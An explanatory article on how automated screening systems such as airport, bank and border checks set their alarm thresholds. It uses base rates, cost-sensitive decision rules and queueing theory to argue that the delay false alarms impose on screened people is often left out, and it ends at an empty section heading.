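# Automated screening that counts missed threats but not the delay it causes

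## How a screening system decides whom to stop

Automated screening uses software to sort large numbers of people, bags, payments or messages into those that may pass and those that need a closer look. Airports scan passengers and luggage, banks score card payments, border agencies compare travellers with watchlists, and AI companies filter the requests users send to their models. Nearly everything these systems check is harmless. The *screener* is the organisation that chooses what the system looks for and how suspicious a case must be before the system stops it. The *screened people* are all those who go through the check.

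Most of these systems work in two steps. Software first turns whatever it can observe, such as the shapes on an X-ray image or the size and place of a payment, into a *score*. In the cleanest case the score is an estimated probability that the person is a real threat. The software then compares the score with a *threshold*. People below the threshold walk on, and people above it go to *secondary inspection*, a slower check that usually needs a member of staff: a pat-down, a bag search, a phone call from the bank. (The arithmetic is the same for people and for things, so "person" below also stands for a bag or a payment.)

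A lower threshold for stopping people catches more threats, but it also stops more harmless people, who then wait, sometimes along with everyone behind them. Screeners take the blame for threats that get through, while the people being screened do most of the waiting, so it matters a good deal whether the calculation that sets the threshold includes that waiting.

### Two kinds of error, and the base rate

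A *miss*, or false negative, is a real threat that the system lets through. A *false alarm*, or false positive, is a harmless person whom the system stops. Engineers usually quote the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless people the system stops. That rate can be low even when nearly every alarm is false, because the share of alarms that are false also depends on the *base rate*, the share of people screened who are real threats.

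Suppose that 1,000,000 people pass through a checkpoint and 10 of them carry a weapon. The system detects 95% of the carriers and raises a false alarm on 5% of everyone else. On average, it stops 9.5 carriers and about 50,000 other people. So about 1 alarm in 5,300 is real, and an inspector who checked 100 alarms a day would find a carrier about once every 53 working days.

The base rate in this example is close to a real one. In 2024 the Transportation Security Administration, which screens airline passengers in the United States, found 6,678 firearms while screening more than 904 million people, or 7.4 per million (TSA, 2025). The rate the year before was 7.8 per million. Neither rate includes guns that officers missed, so the rates at which people carried guns must be higher.

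The false-alarm rate in the example isn't unusually bad by the standards of computer security either. In 2000 Stefan Axelsson warned that software for detecting intruders in computer networks would be of little use without a very low false-alarm rate. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that most machine-learning detectors still had false-alarm rates of around 1 in 100, with a rare exception reaching 1 in 1,000. Newer detectors may do better, but even a rate of 1 in 1,000 would give the checkpoint above about 1,000 false alarms for its 9.5 real ones.

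Screeners can also badly misjudge their false-alarm rate. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) describes a system that monitors 1,000 attributes of each person, such as places visited and payments made, and flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching any given attribute, so they match 5 on average. Their chance of matching at least 15 is about 0.0226%, which means about 226 false alerts in a city of one million innocent people. The threshold can seem much stricter than it is because the chance of matching 15 particular attributes, chosen in advance, is about 3 in 10^35, but the system flags a person who matches any 15 of the 1,000.

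Small changes to such a system can greatly increase the number of false alerts. If the screener doubled the number of attributes to 2,000 and left the threshold at 15 matches, the same formula would give about 83,000 false alerts instead of 226. Raising the threshold would bring the number down again, but the system would miss more threats. Pollanen's model covers only innocent people, so it can't be used alone to choose the threshold. The screener also has to decide how much harm to assign to a false alert and to a missed threat.

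### Deriving the best threshold

Plain accuracy is not a suitable goal. At the checkpoint above, a system that never stopped anyone would be right about 999,990 people out of 1,000,000, an accuracy of 99.999%, compared with about 95% for the system that catches nearly all the carriers. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, pointed out that this happens in practice with decision trees, which classify cases by asking a series of branching questions. When one class is rare, standard methods for simplifying the tree often reduce it until it assigns every case to the common class.

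The alternative is a *loss function*, a rule that assigns a penalty to each kind of error. The screener then builds the system to minimize the expected total penalty. *F* is the penalty for a false alarm, *M* is the penalty for a miss, and *p* is the probability that the person at the checkpoint is a threat, given everything the system has observed. For now, we assume that correct decisions carry no penalty.

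- If the system stops the person, it makes an error only if the person is harmless, which has probability 1 − *p*. The expected cost of stopping is (1 − *p*) × *F*.
- If the system lets the person through, it makes an error only if the person is a threat. The expected cost of letting them through is *p* × *M*.

Stopping is the cheaper choice when (1 − *p*) × *F* is less than *p* × *M*. Adding *p* × *F* to both sides turns this into *F* < *p* × (*F* + *M*), and dividing by (*F* + *M*) gives the rule:

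$$p > \frac{F}{F + M}$$

The system should stop a person when the probability of a threat exceeds the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the costs of a false alarm and a missed threat. Elkan's paper is the usual reference for this result.

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by *F* gives a threshold of 1 / (1 + *R*), where *R* is the *cost ratio*, the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 99 times as bad, it is 1%, and if a miss is a million times as bad, it is almost exactly one in a million. Only the ratio matters, so doubling both costs doesn't change the threshold. A screener who finds it distasteful to put a price on a missed weapon can therefore decide instead how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss, a number that any threshold implies.

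The assumption that correct decisions carry no loss is slightly wrong for most checkpoints, because an inspection takes the same staff time whether or not it turns up a weapon. The general version of the rule therefore uses net losses: the extra loss from stopping a harmless person rather than letting them pass, and the extra loss from letting a threat pass rather than stopping it. *Binary Choice with Asymmetric Loss in a Data-Rich Environment* (Babii, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes the resulting threshold as the share of false positives in the total net losses. If every inspection carries a loss of *k* and always finds any threat present, the threshold is exactly *k* / *M*, where *M* is the loss from a miss. When *M* is millions of times larger than *k*, the two formulas give almost the same threshold.

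A more serious condition is that *p* must be a real probability. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) defines a score as *calibrated* if the share of actual positives among the cases with a given score equals that score. For example, 1 in 100 of the people who score 1% should turn out to be a threat. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains that with a calibrated classifier, the screener knows how to move the threshold when the cost ratio or the base rate changes. If the probabilities are overconfident, a threshold derived from costs no longer controls the errors as intended, which *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (2026) identifies as a weakness of the whole approach.

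One common way to lose calibration is to train the system on data in which threats are far more common than in real life. Elkan proved a formula for correcting a probability when the base rate changes, which is easiest to follow in odds. The detector in the checkpoint example is 19 times as likely to raise an alarm on a carrier as on a harmless person (95% against 5%), so an alarm multiplies the odds of a threat by 19. If half the people in the training data are carriers, the odds start at 1 to 1 and an alarm raises them to 19 to 1, a probability of 95%. At the checkpoint, the odds start at 1 to 99,999 and the same alarm raises them to only about 1 to 5,300. A screener who relied on the 95% figure there would overestimate the probability of a threat by a factor of about 5,000.

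Accuracy figures don't reveal such faults. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (Cui, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two classifiers that have the same accuracy and rank positive cases above negative ones equally well. One gives a negative case a 0.7 probability of being positive, and the other gives its counterpart 0.8. With a threshold of 0.75, only the second would raise a false alarm.

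Calibration is hard to check for very rare threats. Confirming that a group has a risk of 1 in 5 million per person would mean following many times 5 million people. So in such cases the formula is probably more useful for working out which harms a threshold takes into account than for setting the threshold precisely.

### Heavy weights and missing costs

The derivation allows the cost ratio to be any size. In Elkan's example, a bank may rationally refuse a large credit card payment even when it is most likely legitimate. In his illustrative figures, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one brings a benefit of $20. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 3.8%,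 so it should refuse one that has a 95% chance of being legitimate. For a $100 payment, the threshold is about 15%.

Aviation produces far larger ratios. The cost analysis for the US government's rule authorising body scanners at airports, summarised in TSA's *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016), put the direct cost of a bomb on board at between $1.1 billion for a medium-sized Boeing 737 and $4.8 billion for an Airbus A380. Most of that is loss of life, valued at $9.1 million per person. If a false alarm costs $12 in everybody's time, even the lower figure makes a miss about 90 million times as costly as a false alarm. A screener would not be wrong to use that ratio for bombs.

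It would be a mistake, though, to combine that figure with the 7.4 firearms per million passengers. The base rate and the damage from a miss have to describe the same threat, and this calculation would pair the frequency of guns in bags with the damage from a bomb on a passenger, which is far rarer.

*Misweighting* means leaving a real cost out of the loss function. A screener can weight misses heavily without misweighting, and the size of the cost ratio doesn't show whether a cost was left out. Two screeners could both arrive at a ratio of one million, and so use the same threshold, even though the first counted everything a false alarm costs anyone and the second counted only its own wage bill. Only the second has misweighted. The remedy is to add the missing cost, though misses may still have a very heavy weight afterward.

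Babii and colleagues stress that the losses in such a system are "typically not estimated". A policymaker or other decision-maker sets them before the statistical work begins, using a judgement about welfare or a cost-benefit analysis. More data improve the estimate of *p* but can't supply a loss that nobody entered, and a more powerful algorithm will only get closer to the minimum of a total that leaves that loss out.

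The theory has always allowed for delay. Elkan noted at the outset that a cost need not be money and "can also be a waste of time". If a loss function leaves out waiting, it is because the screener decided to omit it or never made a decision about it. A later section discusses why.

This definition counts a burden no matter who bears it. A fair objection is that a screener, such as a private bank, may be entitled to count only the burdens it bears itself. But the bank in Elkan's example does count the customer's annoyance, presumably because an annoyed customer can take their business elsewhere, and then the bank loses too. A traveller at a border or an airport checkpoint usually has no such choice, so the screener loses nothing however long the traveller waits. A public agency that screens on behalf of the public also has a weak claim to ignore the burden on the public.

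### Who pays for a false alarm

When there is a false alarm at a checkpoint, the screener pays for the staff time that the inspection takes, and the stopped person loses time waiting for the inspection and going through it. If the inspection holds up the line, other people wait too, including many whom the system never stopped.

For its body-scanner rule, TSA estimated that the scanners would cost $2.15 billion in total from 2008 to 2017, and attributed more than 98% of that to its own spending on staff, training and equipment. Passengers' time came to $29 million, a little over 1%. TSA's explanation of that figure covers passengers who decline the scanner and take a pat-down instead. Each loses 150 seconds, 70 waiting for an officer of the same gender and 80 during the pat-down, which is worth about $1.80 at the $43.44 an hour that TSA first used for a passenger's time. The explanation doesn't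 mention time lost by passengers whom the scanner stops by mistake.

Public commenters on the proposal estimated a far higher cost of delay, from $450 million to $15.2 billion a year. TSA replied that the scanners did not lengthen the overall process, because the X-ray machines for carry-on bags were already the slowest part of the checkpoint. If that was true everywhere, the third cost was close to zero, and the dispute was more about how the queue worked than about the value of people's time. The highest public estimate was more than 30 times the lowest, which suggests that few of the participants had a good way to measure the cost of delay.

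A running example with invented numbers shows the effect on the threshold. A missed threat costs $10 million. Each inspection takes $2 of staff time and delays the stopped person by 12 minutes, mostly in the kind of queue the next section explains. If that person's time is worth $50 an hour, the delay costs $10.

| Cost of one false alarm | Who bears it | Amount | Threshold once the loss function includes it |
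|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time | The screener | $2 | 1 in 5 million |
| The stopped person's delay | The stopped person | $10 | About 1 in 830,000 |
| Delay to others in the queue | Everyone behind | Depends on how busy the inspection point is | Higher still |

The first threshold is based only on staff time and equals $2 divided by $10,000,002, or 1 in 5 million. Including the stopped person's delay raises the cost of a false alarm to $12, so the threshold becomes $12 divided by $10,000,012, or about 1 in 830,000. This is six times the first threshold, although the value of a miss hasn't changed.

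At the checkpoint described at the beginning, a million people pass through and 10 are carriers. If secondary inspection always finds the weapon, the sixfold difference between the thresholds doesn't affect what the system should do with people who set off the alarm. About 1 in 5,300 of them is a carrier, which is far above either threshold, so the system should stop them all, even though nearly every alarm is false. At $12 each, the 50,000 false alarms cost $600,000, while the 9.5 carriers who are stopped would have cost $95 million.

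The two thresholds lead to different decisions about the other 950,000 people, who did not set off the alarm. The detector misses half a carrier on average, so each of them has a probability of about 1 in 1.9 million of carrying a weapon. That is above the threshold of 1 in 5 million for a screener that counts only its staff time, so such a screener should ignore the detector and inspect everybody. The extra inspections cost it $1.9 million and avert an expected loss of $5 million. If the loss function also includes the stopped people's time, the same inspections cost $11.4 million, and the best policy is to let the 950,000 go.

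In this example, leaving out the $10 value of each person's time raises the number of people stopped from about 50,000 to 1,000,000. The example may understate the delay, because it assumes that each of those million people still waits only 12 minutes. A checkpoint that sent everyone to secondary inspection would need many more inspectors to keep the wait to 12 minutes.

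## How extra checks turn into waiting time

In the running example, each stopped person loses 12 minutes, but that figure holds only for a particular number of stops per hour. If the system stops more people and the number of inspectors stays the same, everyone at secondary inspection waits longer, and the wait grows much faster than the number of stops. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives formulas for this growth.

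### The simplest queue

Suppose one inspector checks people from a single line in the order they arrive. The system sends people to the line at random moments, on average λ per hour (the *flag rate*). While busy, the inspector finishes an average of μ people per hour (the *service rate*). Most inspections are short and a few are long. (The gaps between arrivals and the lengths of inspections both follow exponential distributions, which makes this an M/M/1 queue.) The *utilisation*, λ/μ, is the share of the inspector's capacity in use.

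People wait even when the inspector has spare capacity, because arrivals are uneven and the inspector can't save idle time for later. If the system flags three people within a minute, two of them wait. If it then flags nobody for 20 minutes, the inspector is probably idle for some of that time. As utilisation rises, the inspector has fewer quiet spells in which to clear a backlog.

Two facts are enough to work out the average time, *W*, that a person spends at the inspection point. A person who joins the line finds *L* people there on average. They have to wait for all those inspections and then go through their own, so *W* = (*L* + 1)/μ. The number of people present also equals the arrival rate multiplied by the time each person stays, which mathematicians call Little's law. For example, if 15 people arrive per hour and each stays 12 minutes, 3 are present on average. Putting *L* = λ*W*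 into the first equation gives:

$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda} \qquad\qquad L = \frac{\lambda}{\mu - \lambda}$$

Both formulas divide by μ − λ, the spare capacity. The inspection lane in the running example can handle 20 people an hour, so an average inspection takes 3 minutes. At a flag rate of 10 an hour, the average visit to the lane lasts 6 minutes, half of it waiting. At 15 an hour it lasts 12 minutes, the figure used so far. At 19 an hour it lasts 60 minutes, 57 of them waiting. So raising the flag rate by about a quarter, from 15 to 19, makes the visit five times as long. At 20 or more, the formulas no longer apply, because the line keeps growing as long as people arrive at that rate.

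Airport runways behave similarly. In his MIT lecture slides *Queueing Systems*, Odoni (2006) gave the example of a hypothetical airport whose runway is busy 99.2% of the time, with an average delay of 43 minutes per aircraft. If runway charges reduce traffic so that the runway is busy 89.9% of the time, the average delay falls to a little over 3 minutes. He also described how, in 2000, airlines added more than 300 takeoffs and landings a day at New York's LaGuardia airport, which had been handling about 1,050, and brought it close to gridlock. A lottery for slots then cut takeoffs and landings by about 10%, and delays fell dramatically.

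### The delay that one inspection imposes on others

When the system flags one more person, people who arrive later may wait longer too. *Externalities in queues as stochastic processes* (Jacobovic and Mandjes, 2022) defines this effect as the total waiting time that other customers would save if the extra customer gave up on being served.

The formula for its average comes from *L*. If 3 people are present on average, people spend 3 person-hours at the inspection point in every hour. Raising the flag rate slightly increases that total by μ/(μ − λ)² hours for each extra person flagged (this is the derivative of *L* with respect to λ). The extra person's own visit accounts for 1/(μ − λ) of it, and other people bear the rest:

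$$\frac{\mu}{(\mu-\lambda)^2} - \frac{1}{\mu-\lambda} = \frac{\lambda}{(\mu-\lambda)^2}$$

The table applies this to the lane that handles 20 people an hour, assuming that each inspection costs $2 in staff time and that an hour of anyone's time is worth $50.

| Flag rate (per hour) | Utilisation | People present | Time each person spends | Delay imposed on others by one more inspection | Full cost of one more false alarm |
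|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 1 | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | $12 |
| 15 | 75% | 3 | 12 minutes | 36 minutes | $42 |
| 19 | 95% | 19 | 60 minutes | 19 hours | $1,002 |

At 15 flags an hour, the $42 is made up of $2 for staff, $10 for the stopped person's own delay and $30 for the delay to others. In the previous section, a cost of $12 gave a threshold of about 1 in 830,000 for stopping someone. A cost of $42 raises that threshold to about 1 in 240,000, and a cost of $1,002 raises it to about 1 in 10,000. Changing the threshold also changes the flag rate, which in turn changes the cost. A later section shows how to solve for the threshold and the cost together.

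The $42 is the cost of one additional false alarm, so it is the right figure for deciding whether to stop one more person. The hourly cost of all the false alarms is 15 × $12, or $180. Multiplying $42 by 15 would count the same minutes twice, because each person's own delay already includes the waiting that others caused them.

A 3-minute inspection can add a total of 36 minutes to other people's waits because it puts the inspector 3 minutes behind, and everyone who arrives before the inspector next catches up waits 3 minutes longer. On average, about 9 people arrive in that period at 15 arrivals an hour, and about 360 at 19 an hour. Most of them arrive after the extra person has joined the line, and many arrive after that person has left, so nobody at the checkpoint could see the whole effect by looking at the line.

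Long inspections are worse than their length suggests. Jacobovic and Mandjes quote a formula that Haviv and Ritov derived in 1998 for the average delay that an inspection of length *x* imposes on others. Here ρ is the utilisation and *m* is the average of the squared inspection times:

$$\frac{\lambda x}{2(1-\rho)}\left(\frac{\lambda m}{1-\rho} + x\right)$$

Because of the *x*² term, doubling the length of an inspection more than doubles the harm. At 15 an hour in the running example, an inspection of exactly 3 minutes adds about 32 minutes to others' total waiting time, one of 6 minutes adds 72 minutes, and one of half an hour adds 12 hours. The average over all the lengths that occur is the 36 minutes in the table. Jacobovic and Mandjes proved that the harm accelerates this way in every individual case, not only on average.

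A person can impose far more delay on others than they suffer themselves. In another of Odoni's examples, with a runway at 90% utilisation, one additional small aircraft loses $28 through its own delay and costs the other aircraft $711. Economists usually propose charging each user for the delay they impose, so that people come only when it's worth the full cost. That remedy doesn't fit a checkpoint, because the flagged person never decided to join the inspection line. The screener put them there by choosing the threshold, so the screener should take the $30 into account when choosing it.

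### Models of security queues

Researchers have applied queueing theory to security checks for more than 40 years. Gilliam (1979), in *An Application of Queueing Theory to Airport Passenger Security Screening*, used it to help design the screening facilities of a very large airport in the Middle East. He noted that the classical formulas had often proved impractical elsewhere, mainly because real service systems adapt when traffic changes. He thought airport checkpoints were an exception because a checkpoint always has to be available, the procedure has to be the same for everyone, and passengers have no practical alternative. These conditions make the formulas more reliable, but they also mean passengers can do little to shorten the line.

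A designer can also vary how fast the inspectors work. *Design and analysis of a two-stage security screening and inspection system* (2007) treats the speed of the first inspector as a choice, using a curve that relates speed to accuracy. The model gives the best speed and the number of inspectors for each of the two stages. Its main measure of performance is the average wait.

The model closest to the running example describes border crossings between the United States and Canada. In *Modeling Security-Check Queues*, Zhang, Luh and Wang (2011) assumed that a first inspector sees every traveller and sends a certain share on for further inspection. That share is the main decision in the model because it affects both security and waiting. Their central result is that the expected cost of waiting is a *convex* function of the share, so each additional percentage point adds at least as much to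 that cost as the one before.

In the running example, delay is convex in the flag rate. Going from 10 flags an hour to 15 raises the average number of people present from 1 to 3, which adds 2 person-hours of delay per hour. Going from 15 to 19 adds 16. Using the first increase to predict the second would badly underestimate the added delay.

Convexity also makes the best share easier to find. If each additional percentage point adds more delay than the last, while its security benefit stays the same or falls, the screener can raise the share step by step and stop when the next step's delay would outweigh its benefit, because no higher share would be better. Without convexity, the screener might have to compare every possible share.

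Zhang and colleagues used this result to classify checkpoints by capacity as "security-favorable", "security-unfavorable" or "security-infeasible". The category indicates whether better security and shorter waits conflict or go together at that checkpoint. So a share that works at one crossing may not be acceptable at another. The researchers proved the results for a simplified model and found that the results held approximately with several inspectors.

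Lee and Jacobson (2011), in *The impact of aviation checkpoint queues on optimizing security screening effectiveness*, studied an airport with several lanes, some faster and some more thorough. They derived two policies for assigning passengers to lanes. The static policy fixes the share sent to each lane to minimize the average time in the system. The dynamic policy assigns passengers based on the state of the lines, balancing the expected number of real threats detected against the expected time.

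*Dynamic, Risk-Based Aviation Security Screening Policy Performance Analysis Using Simulation* (Jacobson and Lee, 2012) gives an example with two lanes. Passengers arrive at 2.5 a minute. The fast lane handles 3 a minute and detects 75% of threats, while the thorough lane handles 1 a minute and detects 90%. If each lane is treated as a simple queue, the average time for waiting and screening is shortest, at about 1.2 minutes, when about 18% of passengers go to the thorough lane. Doubling that share to 36% raises the average to about 4.1 minutes, and people in the thorough lane spend 10 minutes there. If passengers were assigned to lanes at random, the doubling would raise the overall detection rate only from about 78% to 80%. A good risk score would make the extra time more worthwhile, because the screener could send the riskiest passengers to the thorough lane.

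In their simulation of 1,000 passengers, a weight between 0 and 1 set the relative importance of time and detection. The risk score needed to send someone to the thorough lane changed each time a passenger arrived. Detection was highest with no weight on time, and the average time was shortest with all the weight on time. They also simulated a system like the one in the running example, where everybody gets a primary check and some people get a secondary check. It detected more threats than the two-lane system but moved people through more slowly.

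A screening model can include delay, as these researchers showed. Their model penalized missed threats and time in the system, but they left the burden of resolving alarms, true or false, to future work. The weight on time was also an input, so the model can be used to find the best assignment for any weight but not to decide which weight the screener should choose.

### Checking less as the line grows

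The screener also must decide how long to keep checking each person. More tests reduce the chance of an error but hold up everyone behind. *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* (Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun, 2013) analyses this choice for any service that diagnoses people while others wait. In its model, each person is one of two types, such as threat or harmless. The screener runs imperfect tests one at a time and, after each result, updates the probability that the person is a threat.

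Under the best policy, the inspector keeps testing a person while that probability lies within a certain interval, releases them if it falls below the interval, and treats them as a threat if it rises above. The interval shrinks as the line grows, so the inspector accepts more doubt when more people are waiting. Under some additional conditions, it also shrinks with each test of the same person.

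Two other results are more surprising, and both hold only when there is congestion. First, the base rate affects where the inspector should stop, as well as setting the starting probability. The interval is narrowest when people are hardest to classify in advance, probably because the people waiting will then need long checks too, which makes the inspector's time more valuable. Second, the inspector should sometimes decide against the test results. At a checkpoint, that could mean releasing someone whose test pointed weakly to a threat, because resolving the doubt would delay too many others.

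Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, reached a similar conclusion about people who review the work of AI systems. Their reviewer checks a draft only if the estimated risk of an error exceeds a threshold. That threshold is the cost of a unit of the reviewer's time divided by the product of how quickly review removes risk and the cost of an error that gets through. This resembles the threshold for stopping a person in the previous section, except that the cost of checking now depends on the line.

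In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's numerical examples, risky drafts become more common while the total number of drafts stays the same. The reviewer spends more time checking, the line grows, and each minute of checking delays more drafts. The best threshold for checking a draft therefore rises from about 11% to 33%, so the reviewer lets through many drafts that would previously have been checked. Bartolucci and Vivo describe this as troubling because scrutiny falls just when more of the drafts contain errors.

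A system can make this adjustment automatically. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* describes a design in which software passes uncertain cases to human experts. When the experts can't keep up, the software allows a higher error rate so that it passes on fewer cases.

People seem to make this adjustment poorly. *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* (Kremer and de Véricourt, 2022) reports laboratory experiments that tested it. An early summary, *Diagnostic Accuracy in Congested Environments*, illustrates the task with a triage nurse who orders tests while other patients wait. Participants could gather more information about a case or stop and give a diagnosis, even without any test or while waiting for a result. The experimenters compared these decisions with the best possible policy in a mathematical model of the task.

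Participants adjusted too little to the length of the line. When few cases were waiting, and more testing would have delayed few others, they stopped testing too soon. When many were waiting, they stopped too late and were too reluctant to diagnose without a test or before a result came back. As a result, they made more errors and had higher congestion costs than they would have under the best policy. In principle, they could have improved both accuracy and speed by moving some testing from busy periods to quiet ones. Kremer and de Véricourt list "task completion bias" among the paper's themes, a general term for the tendency to finish what one has started. Another theme is path dependence, in which a decision depends on how the current situation came about as well as on the situation itself.

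Because the best policy is known, a laboratory experiment like this can measure mistakes precisely, but it leaves out much of what professionals know and worry about. *Gatekeeping under Congestion* (Freeman, Robinson and Scholtes, 2020) provides field evidence from more than 350,000 visits to a hospital emergency department, where physicians decide whether to admit patients or send them home. Physicians made more errors when the department was congested. That alone doesn't show that they managed the congestion badly, since the best policy also accepts more errors when many people are waiting.

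A screening system with a fixed threshold doesn't adjust to the length of the line, so it is even less sensitive to congestion than the participants in the laboratory. Compared with the best policy, it tends to stop too few people in quiet hours and too many in busy ones. One argument for keeping the threshold fixed is that if checks become lighter whenever the line is long, an attacker can arrive at the busiest time. Against attackers who can choose when to arrive, adding inspectors at busy times is probably safer than relaxing the threshold, though it costs more.

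### Where the simple model fails

The formulas describe long-run averages under a constant flow, but most checkpoints have peaks. Suppose the lane in the running example receives 30 people an hour for two hours and then 10 an hour for the next six. For the average of 15 an hour, the formula predicts a 9-minute wait before a 3-minute inspection. But during the peak, the line grows by 10 people an hour, and people who arrive at the end of the peak wait about an hour. The line then takes two more hours to clear. Even if arrivals were evenly spaced within each period, the average wait would be 20 minutes. One extra inspection at the start of the peak would delay the next 80 people by 3 minutes each, or 4 hours in total, compared with the 36 minutes in the table.

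The formula can also exaggerate delays. At a steady 19 an hour, a line that starts empty would need several days to approach the averages in the table, so a lane that opens with no line each morning would average less than an hour per person. The 19 hours of delay imposed on others illustrates the risk of running close to capacity all the time, but it is a poor forecast for any particular day.

Screeners can respond to peaks by changing the number of inspectors, which the simple model doesn't allow for. ASU News' *Engineering better airline passenger security* (2020) describes a spreadsheet tool that predicts lines through the day and helps TSA decide when to open another lane. The Congressional Research Service's *Waiting in Queue* suggests that TSA work with airlines to match screeners' schedules more closely to flight schedules. At the US-Canada border, stations open and close inspection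 booths as the line changes. *Performance Analysis of a Queue with Congestion-Based Staffing Policy* models this practice, aiming to keep the average line within a certain range. This flexibility makes Gilliam's case for the classical formulas weaker than it was in 1979.

Delays also depend on the number of inspectors. If two inspectors share one line and the system flags 30 people an hour, utilisation is still 75%, but the average visit falls from 12 minutes to about 7, and the delay that one more inspection adds for others falls from 36 minutes to about 18. With ten inspectors and 190 people flagged an hour, utilisation is 95%. The average visit then takes about 8 minutes, compared with 60 for a single inspector at the same utilisation, and one more inspection adds about 1.9 hours of delay for others instead of 19. A large checkpoint can therefore run closer to capacity than a small one,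 although its waits still rise steeply as it nears full capacity.

These gains assume that people share one line and go to whichever inspector is free. In practice, the advantage over separate lines may be small. When Li, Gao and colleagues (2018) took passengers' strategies and feelings into account in *Network-based queuing model for simulating passenger throughput at an airport security checkpoint*, they found that separate lines performed almost as well as a shared one, or better.

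The model also assumes that the standard deviation of inspection times equals their mean. Bartolucci and Vivo use a more general formula in which the average wait is proportional to 1 + *c*², where *c* is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so *c* = 1 in the simple model. If every inspection took exactly 3 minutes, the wait at 15 an hour would fall by half, from 9 minutes to 4.5. If most were very short and a few were very long, so that *c*² was 3, the wait would double to 18 minutes. A new tool that speeds up the typical inspection can therefore lengthen the line if it also creates a few very slow cases.

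The formulas apply to lines in which everybody stays until the end. This is roughly true of airline passengers, but a customer whose bank holds up a payment may abandon the purchase. If the system flags 25 people an hour and the lane can handle only 20, at least 5 an hour must eventually leave or go through without an inspection. The line then stops growing and the average wait may look tolerable, but some of the harm now comes from missed flights and lost sales. A screening system that measures only the waits of people who reach the inspector won't count these losses.

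The formula for the delay imposed on others covers only people in the inspection line. If that line backs up into the main checkpoint, people whom the system never flagged also wait, so the formula underestimates the delay.

Finally, the model assumes that each flag is independent of the last, but real flags often come in clusters. People who travel together carry similar things, and a badly adjusted scanner may stop one harmless person after another. If the same 15 flags an hour come in groups of five, the average visit in the running example triples from 12 minutes to 36, even though the false-alarm rate and utilisation stay the same.

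## Why the delay is left out of the objective

Screening models can include delay, so when a working system gives it no weight, the reason is probably what its screener is accountable for and what the system's contracts and data record.

### What the screener has to answer for

Suppose a screener cares only about the blame it receives for misses and the cost of its own inspections. *B* is the blame for one miss, measured as the monetary value of any resulting harm to the screener, such as a fine, a public inquiry or a lost contract. The staff cost of one inspection is *k*. Under the first section's rule for inspections that never overlook a threat, this screener's best threshold is *k*/*B*.

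A screener that counted the harm to everyone would replace *B* with *M*, the full harm from a miss, and add *D*, the harm that one more inspection causes by delaying the stopped person and everyone behind them.

$$\text{screener's own threshold} = \frac{k}{B} \qquad\qquad \text{threshold for total cost} = \frac{k + D}{M}$$

In the running example, at 15 flags an hour, *k* is $2 and *D* is $40. If the blame equals the harm, the threshold that minimizes total cost is 21 times the screener's own threshold.

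This happens even when the blame is much smaller than the harm. The screener's threshold is too low whenever *B*/*M* is greater than *k*/(*k* + *D*), which is 2/42 here, or about 4.8%. A screener that faced only $500,000 of blame for a $10 million loss would still stop too many people.

The same inequality shows when the argument fails. An agency can lose its budget and its director can lose their job, but neither can lose as much as everyone else does when an aircraft is destroyed. If the blame for a catastrophe comes to less than 5% of the harm, the screener in this example stops too few people, even though it ignores their delay. Ignoring the delay and undercounting the harm could also cancel out, but only at one flag rate, because *D* changes with the length of the line.

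Suppose the screener gives false alarms no weight. This can happen if it has already paid its inspectors for the shift and so treats another inspection as free. With *k* at zero, the threshold is also zero, and stopping one more person always reduces the expected blame by *p* × *B*, however small *p* is. The screener then does best by stopping people in order of score, highest first, until the inspectors can take no more.

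The number of people stopped now depends on how many inspectors are on duty. In the running example, the screener raises the flag rate toward the lane's limit of 20 an hour, and the average visit grows to an hour or more. Hiring a second inspector for the same line doesn't help much, because the screener can then flag 39 people an hour and the average visit still lasts about an hour.

### Banks that report too much

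Banks face a similar choice when they decide which customers to report for suspected money laundering. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) presents the first formal model of that decision. In the model, a bank pays to monitor a transaction and receives a high or low signal. The government investigates both reported and unreported transactions. It fines the bank if it proves laundering in a transaction the bank didn't report, but never fines a bank for reporting an innocent customer.

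The bank therefore reports a transaction whenever the expected fine for staying silent exceeds the cost of a report. If *q* is the probability of laundering given the signal, *I* the chance that the government uncovers laundering in an unreported transaction, *f* the fine and *c* the cost of a report, the bank reports when

$$q > \frac{c}{I \times f}$$

This is the screener's threshold from before, with *c* as the inspection cost and *I* × *f* as the blame.

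This example uses invented numbers to show how a bank's reporting changes as the fine rises. Suppose that 1% of transactions are laundering, the signal is right 90% of the time, a report costs $100, and the government uncovers 10% of unreported laundering. A high signal then means a 1 in 12 chance of laundering, and a low signal means a 1 in 892 chance. Leaving aside the cost of monitoring, the bank reports nothing if the fine is below $12,000. Between $12,000 and $892,000, it reports only transactions with a high signal. Above $892,000, it reports everything.

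Once the bank reports everything, investigators can't tell which transactions looked suspicious. They prosecute no more laundering than they would without any reports, and society is worse off than with no fines, because the bank still pays for monitoring and paperwork. Takáts calls this dilution "crying wolf". It implies that the fine should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. Greater harm leads the government to investigate more, which makes an unreported case more likely to be discovered, so a smaller fine gives the bank the same incentive. The other main proposal is to discourage false alarms by charging banks a fee for each report.

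The model's measure of social welfare includes the harm from laundering and the costs to the bank and the government, but not the harm to innocent customers whom the bank reports. So its case against excessive reporting doesn't depend on sympathy for the people being screened. Even if the only goal were to catch criminals, it would make sense to limit false alarms, provided that someone has to sort through them.

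### Tests of the crying wolf model

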